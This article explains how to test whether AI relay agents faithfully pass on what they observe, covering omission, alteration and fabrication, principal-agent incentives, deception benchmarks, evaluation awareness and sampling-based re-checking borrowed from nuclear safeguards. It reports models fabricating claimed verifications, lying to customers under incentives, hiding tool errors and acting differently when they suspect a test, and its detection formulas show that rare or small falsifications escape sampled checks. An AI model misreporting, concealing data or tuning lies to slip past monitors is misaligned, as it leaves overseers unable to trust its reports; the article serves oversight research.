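# Checking whether relay agents pass on information faithfully

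## What relay agents are and what faithful transmission means

A relay agent is an AI agent that observes or receives information and passes it to another party that cannot see the original. An AI agent is a program built around a large language model. It plans a step, acts through tools such as a web search or a file reader, looks at the result, and repeats. When several agents split a task, many of them read only what other agents wrote about the material, not the material itself. Research on faithful relaying covers how closely a relay agent's messages match what it saw, and how the receiving party could find out.

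The exchange involves a source, a relay and a coordinator. The source is whatever the relay observed, such as a document, a sensor reading, the result of a tool call or a message from another agent. The relay reads the source and writes a report. The coordinator, which may be a person or another agent, uses the report to make a decision.

Coding tools already work this way. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can start sub-agents, which are separate copies of the model with their own working memory. According to Anthropic's documentation, the parent agent receives only a sub-agent's final message, not its tool calls or their results. A sub-agent may read dozens of files and return a short summary. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends this because it keeps clutter out of the main session. The drawback is that the parent makes decisions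 about files it has not read.

Relays also occur in chains. In *MarkovSim* (2026), a system that runs computational simulations, one agent writes a problem specification, another turns it into a simulation plan, and a third carries out the plan without going back to the specification. An engineer approves both documents, so a person could notice if the plan left out a requirement.

Such designs are not yet widespread. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, and found few that deliberately connect agents to one another. Coding tools were the main exception. When a customer-service system routes a query to a specialist agent, it usually passes along the whole original conversation, so little information can be lost. Faithfulness becomes a problem when the receiving agent gets only another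 agent's report.

Our running example is a relay agent that reads 100 temperature readings from a pump, five of which show overheating. The relay reports to a coordinator that cannot see the readings itself and must decide whether to stop the pump. The plant's operator rewards the relay for the pump's uptime. If the coordinator learns of the overheating, it will stop the pump, and the relay will receive less reward.

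### Fidelity and truth

Fidelity is how closely a forwarded message matches what the relay observed, whether or not the observation was true. Suppose a relay receives 100 readings from a pump's faulty sensor, including five alarming ones that are wrong. If it forwards all 100 unchanged to the coordinator, it has been faithful even though five of the readings are false. Lowering those five to normal values would be unfaithful, even if the new values happened to be correct.

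A relay can faithfully pass on false information, as an experiment by Zeng (2026) in *Faithful, Not Corrective* shows. Zeng sent short briefs, each made of twelve invented facts, along chains of six relays, and in one part of the test replaced a person's name with a wrong one after the third handoff. In every message format, the wrong name survived to the end of at least 83% of the chains. The relays that passed it on were faithful to the message they received. Nothing else in the brief implied the right name, so no relay could have restored it. Checking a relay's fidelity therefore doesn't establish whether the information it received was correct.

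A report can depart from its source in three ways. Omission leaves out an observed fact, as when the relay lists 95 normal readings and does not mention the five abnormal ones. Alteration changes an observed fact, as when the report includes those five readings but gives them normal temperatures. Fabrication adds something the relay never observed, such as a reading from a second sensor confirming that the pump was cool.

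All three occur in systems of language-model agents. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines handoffs in which a summary drops a field or turns an instruction to stop into a caveat. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, reviewed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found agents claiming lookups and verifications they had never performed.

Omission is hard to judge because summaries are meant to leave things out. "Average temperature within limits" may be accurate and still hide the five abnormal readings. A good summary keeps the task-critical data, meaning the facts in the source that would change the coordinator's decision. If every reading counts equally, a relay that copies the 95 normal readings perfectly and drops the other five scores 95%, even though it scores zero on the task-critical data.

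The coordinator's decision rule determines which facts are task-critical. If the coordinator stops the pump after one hot reading, a report that mentions one hot reading and omits four others still leads to the right decision. If it waits for five hot readings, the report must include all five. A relay agent that hasn't been given the rule has to guess which facts to keep.

What a relay should pass on also depends on whom it works for. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act for different people or organisations, and points out that withholding information can be proper for a negotiator but a failure for a compliance agent. A seller's agent need not tell the buyer's agent the lowest price its client would accept. The pump relay and its coordinator both work for the plant, so the relay should give the coordinator the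 five readings.

### Inability, carelessness and intent

The same missing readings can have quite different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

Inability means the relay could not have sent the fact, because the message had no room for it or the model could not handle the material. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compares one agent that keeps its full history over eight attempts at an unfamiliar environment with a chain of eight agents that make one attempt each and inherit only a 300-character note. After eight attempts, the chain did about as well as the single agent had after four. Giving the note-writers instructions did not reduce the loss, and using stronger models did not eliminate it. A longer note helped because it carried raw observations forward, and passing on the complete record eliminated the gap. Some rules take several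 attempts to spot, and an agent that has made only one cannot write down a rule it has not found. The remedy for inability is a longer message, the raw data or, for some tasks, a better model.

A relay agent can be called careless if it had a fact and enough room to pass it on, gained nothing by omitting it, and omitted it anyway. Something close to this happens often. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 41 of those 68, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it.

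Fixed forms help with this. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a travel assistant sends a plain-text request that omits the departure airport, and the booking agent guesses wrong. With a form, the empty field makes the booking agent stop and ask. A form could likewise require the pump relay to fill in the "number of readings above the limit", so that a careless relay would count them.

A relay with a motive to misreport could write a false "0" on the form. The form would still help, because a definite false statement is easier to check than silence, but it wouldn't remove the motive. For a checker's purposes, intent means that the relay misreports because it benefits from doing so. The remedy is to change the relay's incentives or make discovery likely.

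An experimenter can test for intent by holding the facts fixed and varying the motive. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,532 tasks in two versions, identical except that one adds an inducement such as a reward, a threat or a gap in supervision. In some of the tasks, the agent had to report what a tool returned, and the tool produced an explicit error message when it failed. Across nine models, the rate of deceptive reports on these tasks ranged from 2% to 24% in the neutral version and from 27% to 81% with the inducement. Inability cannot explain the increase, because both versions were equally hard.

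A motive does not always have this effect. *Language–Action Decoupling* (Zhang, Febbo and Saini, 2026) simulated a trading firm whose manager sees only the positions that traders say they hold. When the manager divided capital according to those reports, traders misreported in 4 of 1,200 decisions. When capital followed the traders' real positions, so that a false report gained nothing, they misreported in 23. Those 23 look more like slips than strategy. The two experiments' results conflict less than they seem to, because Xu and colleagues wrote the inducement into the task, while traders in the simulated firm would have had to work out that a false report might benefit them, and Zhang and colleagues did not establish that it would have. Neither a misreport nor a motive is enough on its own to show that a relay intended to deceive.

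### Hidden action and the principal-agent account

The coordinator faces what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) whose information and conduct it cannot fully see. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that systems of AI agents fit this description and that designers should borrow the economists' remedies.

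The central idea for relays is hidden action, which economists also call moral hazard. A hidden action is a choice by the relay that the coordinator cannot observe and can only infer from results, such as the pump relay's choice to leave out five readings. The coordinator sees the report and perhaps, some weeks later, a burnt-out motor. The readings are the relay's private information. Economists separate hidden action from hidden information, or adverse selection, where before the job begins the agent conceals what kind of agent it is. An example would be a model that behaves well in testing so that the plant will install it, and suppresses readings afterwards.

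Rauba and colleagues illustrate hidden action with an employer who cannot see whether a miner works hard. Hard work gives a two-in-three chance of a $2,000 find and otherwise a $500 one. Shirking reverses the odds. On a fixed wage the miner has no reason to make the effort, so the employer pays nothing and expects

1/3 × $2,000 + 2/3 × $500 = $1,000.

A bonus of $100, due only on the larger find, makes hard work worth the miner's while. The employer now expects

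2/3 × ($2,000 − $100) + 1/3 × $500 ≈ $1,433.

The bonus works because the miner is more likely to find gold by doing what the employer wants. But an operator who pays the relay for uptime rewards it for hiding the overheating, because the pump then runs longer, at least until it breaks.

The paper claims that concealment is a rational response to imperfect monitoring if a sub-agent has an objective that may diverge from the principal's, has private information about what it saw and did, and knows how the principal oversees it. Agents have private information because each has its own context (the text the model can take into account at one time) and often its own tools. Monitoring is imperfect because a person may need longer to read everything an agent did than to do the task, and a coordinating model has a limited context of its own. Better technology might remove these limits, but Rauba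 and colleagues reply that there would then be little reason to delegate. That seems right for the pump example, where a coordinator that reads all 100 readings needs no relay.

Diverging goals are the more contested premise. Rauba and colleagues support it mainly with tests in which models schemed or deceived, some of them under threat of replacement, and there is room to doubt how far the results apply to ordinary work. In the pump example, however, the goals diverge because of the reward the operator wrote, so the model needs no drive to preserve itself.

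A more serious objection is that many handoffs fail even when the agents share a goal. Rauba and colleagues treat unequal information as harmless when incentives fully align, because they expect agents to report truthfully in that case. The chain of eight agents with their short notes shared a single aim but still lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gains from its history. Wang and colleagues studied failures in teams whose members were all working on the same question, and found that 26% began with a fabrication and another 11% with a misread or dropped observation. (A language model labelled the failures, and Wang and colleagues expect human checks to change some of the labels.) In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six human experts examine seven multi-agent frameworks. Reid and colleagues attribute roughly one in three failures in that study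 to miscoordination between agents, and they discuss this under systems in which one organisation sets every agent's objectives.

The objection limits the account but doesn't refute it. Better incentives will not make a 300-character note longer, but the description of what the coordinator can see holds whatever the cause, and the practical difficulty is there. Shekkizhar and colleagues found cases where lead agents declared documents "not provided" without ever asking the other agents that held them. They write that an outside observer cannot tell such a mistake from deliberate deception without the logs of what happened in each agent's environment.

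### Three questions about a wrong report

Checking a relay can mean finding out whether there is a discrepancy, who caused it, or whether the relay would gain by causing it. A method that works for one of these questions may be useless for the others.

The coordinator can find a discrepancy only by comparing the report with facts known in advance, the source itself, or another agent's report on the same thing. Checking the pump's sensor log again would reveal the five readings.

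It would not show which agent lost the readings. If another agent condensed the relay's report on its way to the coordinator, either of the two could have dropped them. Attribution is the task of finding out which one did. Even careful people get this wrong. In 25 runs from a public collection of failures, Wang and colleagues found that a content filter had crashed the lead agent and the surrounding software had then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In 21 of those runs, the people who labeled the collection had blamed an agent other than the lead.

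The operator can tell from the reward whether a relay would gain by omitting information, even before it sends any reports. Here it would, because rewarding uptime gives the relay an incentive to leave things out. That is a good reason to change the reward or check the relay's reports more closely. It does not prove that any particular omission was deliberate, because a relay with much to gain can also misread a column.

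## Testing relays against known facts

A tester can score a relay's report exactly by inventing a source, giving it to the relay, and comparing the report with the source. This is the strongest check because the tester knows the facts without having to trust another agent. It works only in tests, because in ordinary use the coordinator depends on the relay for facts it doesn't already know.

### Scoring a report

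Suppose a tester generates 100 pump readings, each with its own timestamp, and the relay forwards 96. Of these, 93 match the source and two have a changed temperature. The other has a timestamp that does not occur in the source, so the relay fabricated it. Five source readings are missing.

Recall is the share of the source that arrives intact. Precision is the share of the report that is correct:

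recall = 93/100 = 93%

precision = 93/96 ≈ 97%

An omission lowers recall, a fabrication lowers precision, and an alteration lowers both. The tester needs both numbers because a relay that forwards one correct reading and drops the rest has perfect precision. The tester also needs the timestamps to tell an altered reading from an omission plus a fabrication.

These scores look good, but if the five missing readings are the overheated ones, recall of task-critical data is 0/5 and the coordinator leaves the pump running. A relay that forwarded only those five readings would score 5% on ordinary recall but lead the coordinator to the right decision. Task-critical recall can also mislead, because a relay that forwarded the five hot readings and altered the other 95 to exceed the limit would score 100%. The tester should therefore also check what share of the reported overheating was real, which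 is 5% in this case.

Scoring important facts separately is an old idea. In a 2003 question-answering evaluation described in *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025), human assessors listed the facts that a good answer might contain and marked each one "vital" or "okay". An answer had to include the vital facts to count as good. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) uses a language model to do the labelling, which saves work but makes the answer key depend on the model's judgement.

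A simulation can also measure whether an omission did harm. Zhang and colleagues simulated a trading firm in which two traders each received a private market signal, correct 70% of the time, and chose whether to share it with the other. The simulator recorded withholding whenever a trader kept back a signal that would have raised the firm's value, and separately counted the cases in which the firm demonstrably lost money.

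Lost or distorted facts can lead to wrong answers later. *Ground Truth First* (2026) tests programs that store facts about a user for later use. Its 66 audits compared stored memories with scripts fixed in advance and marked each fact correct, distorted or absent. The system got a later question wrong 24.2% of the time when the relevant fact was distorted or absent, compared with 1.6% when it was stored correctly. Since most of the badly stored facts still led to right answers, a recall score does not measure how often decisions will be wrong.

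### The telephone game

Early experiments on chains of language models were modelled on the children's game in which players whisper a message along a line. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news story was originally about a lorry driver who was fined because slabs had fallen off the lorry. After ten rounds through Thai, the story was about a bus being fined, and after 100 it was about a small car receiving compensation.

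Mohamed and colleagues scored each text by splitting it into small claims and having a judge model check every claim against the original. In the hardest version, which used four other languages and two models chosen at random, the score fell to about 5% after ten rounds. The score measures precision, so a text that only left things out could still score well.

The study concluded that distortion was unavoidable, but that now seems specific to small models from 2024 and earlier, with seven to nine billion parameters, that had to rewrite every sentence. Even for those models, the losses depended on the settings. When the researchers removed nearly all randomness from the model's choice of words, a chain through French lost a little in the first two rounds and then stabilised.

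### Zeng's relay testbed

Zeng's 2026 testbed, the source of the wrong-name experiment described earlier, measures relaying without translation. A program writes a brief by filling templates with twelve invented facts about a software migration, an incident or a logistics job. The facts include people's roles, quantities, deadlines, dependencies and prohibitions. The first relay receives the brief and must restate all of it in an assigned format. Each later relay sees only the previous message. After each of the six handoffs, or hops, a grader model answers twelve questions from the message alone.

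Most of the design is meant to keep other effects from being mistaken for relay errors. Zeng generated the facts with a program because scoring against another model's summary would have measured agreement between models. Because the values are invented, the grader also can't answer from general knowledge. A program confirmed that every fact appeared word for word in the original brief, so any fact missing later must have been lost during the relay.

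A search for exact words misses paraphrases, such as when the brief gives a deadline of "7 days" and a relay writes "one week". The main measure of recall therefore uses the grader's answers, which a program compares with the original facts. The grader must answer "unknown" if the message lacks the fact. The second measure counts the facts whose original wording is still in the message. It doesn't need a model, so it can help check the grader.

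The two measures fail in different ways. For the strong relay, the word search scored lists of labelled values 8.3 points lower than the grader's questions did, because that format rewords facts without losing them. For the weak relay, the word search gave the higher score in three formats, because the messages kept the right words but no longer connected them correctly, as if a pump report put the right temperature next to the wrong time.

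The same strong model graded every message. If the weak relay's model had graded its own messages, its reading errors would have been counted as relaying errors.

The strong relay was DeepSeek-v4-flash, which also did the grading in separate calls. The weak one was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Zeng tested the strong relay on 100 briefs and the weak one on 50, in all five formats. The table gives results for the 50 briefs that both relays handled.

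| Format | What the relay writes | Strong relay: recall after six hops | Weak relay: recall lost between hops 1 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise prose | Prose, with an instruction to convey every fact and keep names and numbers exact | 1.000 | 14.5 points |
| Free prose | Prose with no further instruction on style | 0.998 | 21.8 points |
| JSON | A form with six fixed fields | 0.997 | 4.7 points |
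| Triples | Lines of subject, predicate and object | 0.985 | 20.7 points |
| Key-value | A list of values, each with its own label | 0.977 | 14.2 points |

Over all 100 briefs, the strong relay's recall after six hops was at least 0.973 in every format. Most of the loss occurred at the first hop, when the relay converted the brief into the new format. When each relay also had to explain which item was most urgent, its messages grew by 24% to 53%, but recall changed by no more than 1.8 points.

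The weak relay's recall after six hops ranged from 0.612 for triples to 0.817 for precise prose. It had difficulty filling in the JSON form, and its recall after the first hop was only 0.800, against 0.962 for precise prose. Once the facts were in the form, though, it copied them well, and recall fell by less than five percentage points over the next five hops. Zeng attributes this to the fixed fields, which give each fact a stable place, though the model's familiarity with JSON might also explain it. For a short chain or a strong relay, precise prose is better because it kept every fact in messages 26% shorter than the JSON ones.

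Some other studies found much steeper losses, such as a fall in accuracy from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegated planning. Zeng attributes these losses to stages that transform the content instead of copying it. The chain of agents with 300-character notes is consistent with this explanation. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* grades those notes against 323 known facts, using a reader model that can choose "the note does not say". For the two strongest models, a fact that was right in one note was still right in the next 87% to 89% of the time. At that rate, only about half the facts would remain after six handoffs unless later agents rediscovered them. Near-perfect relaying seems to need a capable model, an instruction to keep everything, and enough room to do so.

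The twelve questions measure only recall. A relay could invent a thirteenth fact without lowering its score, and omitting a prohibition lowers the score no more than omitting a reviewer's name. A test of the pump relay would also have to measure precision and task-critical recall.

### An error inserted on the way

For the wrong-name experiment, Zeng used the weak relay and split each chain in two after the third hop. One branch continued unchanged, while the other received the wrong name for a task's owner. Both branches had the same history, so any difference between them came from the wrong name rather than ordinary drift.

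The wrong name survived to the sixth hop in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. In the unchanged branches, the right name survived in 86% to 100%. The relays passed on false information about as reliably as true information, and a rigid format did not help them correct it.

The error did not detectably damage the other eleven facts, possibly because none of them depended on the owner's name. The experiment did not include errors that could affect other facts, such as a wrong start date that leads a relay to miscalculate a deadline. It also covered only the 164 of 200 chains that still contained the right name to replace.

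Discussion among agents does not always remove a false report. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), groups of agents had to piece together a fact from evidence split among them. When a key agent lied, honest agents sometimes kept relaying the false evidence after the liar had left.

### What the relay is told to do

Zeng told every relay to pass on the complete brief. Results can be worse without such an instruction, as *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) found by replicating a telephone-game experiment. In the original experiment, 15 agents passed a message along a chain, each told to relay it "as accurately as possible". The replication ran 100 chains with that instruction, 100 with no instruction about accuracy, and 100 in which agents were told to be as inaccurate as possible.

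Messages drifted from the original significantly faster without the accuracy instruction. The difference between no instruction and the instruction to be inaccurate was not statistically significant (p = 0.079), but a result so close to the usual threshold is only weak evidence that the two conditions are alike.

*The PIMMUR Principles* treats the accuracy instruction as a flaw because the paper is about whether simulated societies behave like human ones without prompting. For someone building a relay, the same instruction is an easy improvement. The size of the improvement is hard to tell from this experiment, which used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, and scored messages by their overall similarity in meaning to the original. Changing one temperature from 96 to 69 degrees might barely affect such a score, but it would change the coordinator's decision.

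Mohamed and colleagues also found that stricter prompts preserved more. More recent evidence suggests that a relay needs to be told what to keep as well as how careful to be. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) compared two instructions for writing a short memory of a session. One asked for a plain summary, and the other asked the writer to keep whatever a reader would need to recompute the answer. Neither named the important fact, which was a dull governing rule among eye-catching details.

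As the space for the memory shrank, the plain summaries kept the distractions and a mistaken conclusion but dropped the rule. The rate at which readers could recover the right answer fell from 0.46 to zero with these summaries, but stayed between 0.56 and 0.82 with the other instruction. A bad summary could also be worse than none, because readers with a plain summary repeated the wrong answer in up to 39% of trials, while readers with an empty memory always declined to answer. The experiment used one pair of models and three artificial subjects, so the exact rates may not apply in other settings.

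The writers in *Reclaim Evaluation* had the rule in front of them and only had to select it, whereas the writers of the 300-character notes often had not yet found it. The pump relay also only has to select, because the hot readings are in its log. "Include every reading above the limit" would therefore be a better instruction for it than "summarise the readings".

### Separating lying from not knowing

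A tester cannot tell from a recall score why a fact is missing. Before calling a false report a lie, the tester must show that the relay knew it was false.

One way to detect ignorance is to give the writer more evidence and see whether the message improves. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* let each note-writer read the records of all earlier attempts, while keeping the note at 300 characters. On the environments with the largest losses, this recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models. The extra records should not have helped so much if the writers had already known the rules and just failed to mention them.

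To detect lying, a tester can first confirm that a model knows a fact and then give it a motive to lie about it. The paired tasks of Xu and colleagues show the effect of a motive, but not what a model knew in any particular case. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test that first confirms what the model knows.

KnownLieBench contains 112 customer-service cases across eight fields, including airline refunds, security deposits and health-insurance claims. Each case has a written policy and a customer record. In 64 cases the company owes the customer something, such as a refund to the customer's card, and in the other 48 it is right to refuse. These 48 cases test whether the models, and the model that judges them, can recognise a justified refusal.

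The model first answers a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to, with access to the policy and the record but with no customer present and no business incentive. The same model then acts as the company's agent in a conversation of up to ten turns with a simulated customer. Only cases where the customer is owed something and the model answered the neutral question correctly count towards the deception rate.

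The conversation has three versions. In the control version, the agent has no conflicting incentive. In the incentive version, it has a private business objective that favours refusing the customer, but no instruction to lie. In the instructed version, it has orders to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation. A judge model looks for false claims and must quote the agent's words for each one. A program counts a claim only if the quotation matches something the agent wrote.

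The models with published results usually knew when the customer was owed something, answering the neutral question correctly in 89.2% to 100% of those cases. In the control version, they made false claims in at most 2.1% of conversations. The average rate of false claims across 18 models rose to about 24% with an incentive alone and was about 69% with instructions to lie.

The models behind those averages differed widely. GPT-5.5 made no false claims with either the incentive or the instructions, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in more than half of conversations with the incentive alone. With a distrustful customer, Gemini-2.5-Flash lied in 9% of conversations when it had only an incentive and in 88% when it had instructions. A test that only instructed models to lie would therefore be a poor guide to how they behave when they only have an incentive.

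The customer's initial trust had almost no effect on how often the agents lied, but it did affect how often the customer detected the lies. Among the 11 models that lied most under the incentive, distrustful customers detected 72% of the lies and trusting customers detected 32%.

The neutral question confirms only that the model knows what the customer is owed. If the agent invents a fee or a deadline, that also counts as a false claim, even though nobody checked what the model knew about it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* therefore gives a narrower figure, counting only lies from conversations in which the agent never disclosed what the customer was owed. For the 15 models with saved conversations, this lowers the rate under the incentive from 21.9% to 14.7%. In a validation sample, human reviewers also rejected 9.3% of the claims the judge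 had labelled as lies.

KnownLieBench studies customer service, not relaying. Its agents work for one party and speak to another whose interests conflict, whereas the pump relay and its coordinator both work for the plant. Its rates can't serve as estimates for relays, but the method would transfer easily. A tester could give the relay the pump log with no reward at stake and ask how many readings exceed the limit. If it answers "five", the tester starts a fresh session with the same log and adds the reward for uptime. If the relay then reports no overheating, ignorance would be an unlikely explanation, though the relay might still have made a mistake the second time. Repeating the second session without the reward would show how often it makes such mistakes.

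*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a set-up closer to a relay's work. One simulated drone sees every target and is the only link to a second drone. It can forward the targets' true values or distort them for its own benefit, and the experimenters compare its messages with the truth. They call a distortion strategic if it raises the relay's expected payoff and leaves the whole system no better off than a truthful report would. This definition is based on incentives, so adding a knowledge check would be useful.

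### How far test results carry over

Generated facts are easier to handle than much of what real relays read. Each of Zeng's briefs was in English and stated all twelve of its facts outright. A real pump log might show overheating only as a gradual trend, and a relay that copies numbers perfectly could still fail to notice it. The comparison between strong and weak relays used only two models, which differ in size, maker and how they were run.

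Zeng's relays were told to be complete and had nothing to gain by leaving facts out. Their recall of 0.973 shows that relays can pass on nearly all the facts under those conditions, but it is little evidence of how a relay behaves when it loses reward for reporting overheating. Before relying on the pump relay, a tester would have to repeat the test with the uptime reward in place, and again with the kind of short summary that the coordinator receives.

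A relay may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real ones. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The newest model in each company's family did best. These results show that models can recognise many tests when asked to, but not that they consider whether they are being tested while they work.

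Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This correlation may not be causal, because some episodes may have looked both more artificial and more dangerous. In one case, a model reasoned that the correct response to the test might be to refuse, but then carried out the unsafe instruction.

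Experiments that add or remove such reasoning come closer to showing cause, but their results conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which the change affected how often models took covert actions, and another in which it had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models.

If a relay behaves better when it suspects a test, a tester will underestimate how often it omits readings at the plant. The tester could also overestimate omissions, since Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave worse if it believes its actions have no real consequences. Making the generated log look like the plant's own, with the usual gaps and irrelevant entries, would give the relay fewer clues that it is being tested.

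## Re-checking a sample of reports in deployment

Once a relay is in use, the coordinator has no answer key, but it can often re-check a report by going back to the source. For the pump, it could open the sensor log or send a technician with a thermometer. Both take time, so the coordinator can re-check only a sample of reports.

### How many reports to re-check

Three probabilities describe a re-checking scheme. The re-check probability, q, is the chance that the coordinator re-checks a given report. The detection probability, d, is the chance that re-checking a false report raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that re-checking an accurate report raises one. The coordinator catches a given false report with probability q × d. For example, if q is 20% and d is 90%, it catches 18% of false reports on average.

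Its chances are better when several readings are false, because catching one is reason enough to open the whole log. Suppose the relay forwards all 100 pump readings but has lowered the five hot ones to normal temperatures. If the coordinator re-checks n readings at random and the comparison is exact, its chance of finding at least one of the five is

1 − C(95, n) / C(100, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Ten re-checks give a 42% chance and 20 give 68%. It takes 45 to reach 95%.

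Nuclear inspectors plan their visits in the same way. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017) gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wants to detect the removal of 75 kg of uranium-235, the amount it treats as significant for this kind of fuel. Each assembly holds 5.2 kg, so removing that much would mean replacing at least 15 assemblies with dummies. Measuring five assemblies at random then gives a 56% chance of finding a dummy. That is a higher chance of detection than ten re-checks give for the pump, where only five readings are false.

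In a long stream of reports, the number of checks depends on the share that is false and hardly at all on the total. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, use this to audit companies that sell access to language models and might secretly substitute a cheaper model. The auditor needs

N = log η / log(1 − αd)

checks, where α is the share of false responses and η is the risk of missing the fraud that the auditor will accept. With α at 10%, η at 5% and a weak test that recognises only 1% of false responses, N is about 3,000, even if the company answers billions of requests a day. With a perfect test, N would be 29.

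This relies on Guo and colleagues' assumption that a company has to cheat on at least 10% of requests to profit from cheating. But a relay might gain by falsifying a few readings. If the pump's log held a million readings and five were false, the coordinator would have to re-check about 450,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding one. Random sampling is therefore better at exposing a relay that misreports often than at finding a rare false report. It also can't find readings that the relay left out, because the coordinator samples only from the readings that arrived.

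### How much disagreement to tolerate

When the coordinator compares a reported number with a stored log, any difference is an error. A difference from a fresh measurement is harder to interpret, because two measurements of the same thing rarely agree exactly, even when both are reported faithfully. The coordinator therefore has to choose a tolerance and raise an alarm only when the difference exceeds it.

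Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Lie Rarely, Lie Big*, a study of robots that survey an area together, give formulas for the effect of the tolerance. Each measurement has a random, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, so the difference between two honest measurements has standard deviation σ√2. If τ is the tolerance and δ is the amount by which a report is false, then

f = 2Φ(−τ / σ√2)

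d = Φ((δ − τ) / σ√2) + Φ((−δ − τ) / σ√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table applies the formulas to a pump whose temperature measurements have a standard deviation of one degree.

| Tolerance | False-alarm rate f | d for a reading lowered by 2 degrees | d for a reading lowered by 5 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 15.7% | 50% | 98% |
| 2.77 degrees | 5% | 29% | 94% |
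| 4 degrees | 0.5% | 8% | 76% |

A wider tolerance lowers f and d together. Only a more precise comparison improves both.

When most reports are accurate, even a 5% false-alarm rate can produce as many false alarms as correct ones. Suppose the relay has lowered five of 100 readings by five degrees, and the coordinator re-measures all 100 with a tolerance of 2.77 degrees. The coordinator should expect about five correct alarms and about five false ones. An alarm is therefore a reason to check the reading again, but weak grounds for accusing the relay.

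Noise also reduces the chance that a sample will reveal a false report. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger et al., 2021) describes how inspectors allow for this. They calculate how many false items a random sample is likely to contain, and then the chance that measurement error hides all of them. For 20 re-checks of the pump readings, the chance of detection falls from 68% with an exact comparison to 66% if the relay lowered the hot readings by five degrees, and to 26% if it lowered them by two. The IAEA sets its tolerance at three standard deviations of the measurement error, which keeps false alarms rare but makes small discrepancies harder to detect.

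A running total can detect small, recurring discrepancies. In Anand and Pappas's scheme, each robot adds up the differences between its own measurements and a neighbour's, after subtracting an allowance of 1.69σ from each difference. The total can't fall below zero, and an alarm sounds when it passes about 1.6σ. Two successive differences of 2.6σ would each be within the tolerance of 2.77σ, but together they bring the total to 1.82σ and raise the alarm.

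The coordinator can also combine quick checks with precise ones. In another of Geist's examples, inspectors facing 200 items get a 50% chance of detection from ten measurements. Six check only whether nuclear material is present, three check whether the amount is roughly right, and one is a precise laboratory analysis. For the pump, the coordinator could compare the highest temperature in the log with the highest in the report every day, and send a technician once a month.

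### Re-checks in a team of robots

In the formulas so far, the coordinator sets q. When several agents in a team decide for themselves what to re-check, q depends on their choices. Anand and Pappas studied this in a simulation where four robots map a grid of 36 cells, each with an unknown value. One robot may be reporting false values, and the others don't know which.

Each robot can take 14 measurements. Covering the grid takes nine from each robot, which leaves five spare, and re-measuring a cell uses one measurement, as measuring a new cell does. Each robot shares its map with its neighbours, the robots it can exchange messages with directly. A cell with one measurement is provisional. If a second robot's measurement agrees within the tolerance, the team keeps the average. If it disagrees, the team drops the cell, so a false alarm removes an accurate part of the map.

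The study derives a lower bound on the chance that some neighbour re-checks a given record:

q ≥ 1 − Π (1 − 1/E)^s.

The symbol Π means that the terms for all the reporting robot's neighbours are multiplied together. For each neighbour, E is the largest number of provisional entries it has to choose from for re-checking while the record is waiting, and s is the smallest number of re-checks it makes in that time. A neighbour that picks one of E entries at random misses the record with probability 1 − 1/E, and misses it s times in a row with probability (1 − 1/E)^s. Multiplying over the neighbours gives the chance that they all miss it, and subtracting that from one gives the chance that at least one finds it.

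With three neighbours, ten competing entries each and four draws each, there are 12 draws in all:

q ≥ 1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 0.72.

With 20 competing entries for each neighbour, the bound falls to 0.46. With ten entries and eight draws each, it rises to 0.92.

The derivation assumes that robots choose among the waiting entries uniformly and independently. Anand and Pappas tested the bound on honest teams, using the records of the robot with the fewest neighbours, which are the hardest to get re-checked. In a team of scripted robots that followed the assumption exactly, neighbours re-checked 35% of these records, and the bound was 19%. In a team run by Qwen3-8B, a small language model, they re-checked 72%, and the bound was 41%. The bound held in both cases but was only a little over half the actual rate. The researchers calculated the bound from the draws the robots had actually made, so it could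 not have predicted q in advance.

The language-model robots chose which records to re-check almost uniformly. When the list of records waiting to be re-checked included any from the robot under study, those records made up 72% of the list on average, and the robot's neighbours picked one of them 75% of the time. In later experiments with a dishonest robot, the others re-checked 68% of its false records and 62% of its accurate ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They could see the recorded values but did not use them to single out false records. Their choices were not independent, though, because the robots announced their plans and took one another's announcements into account.

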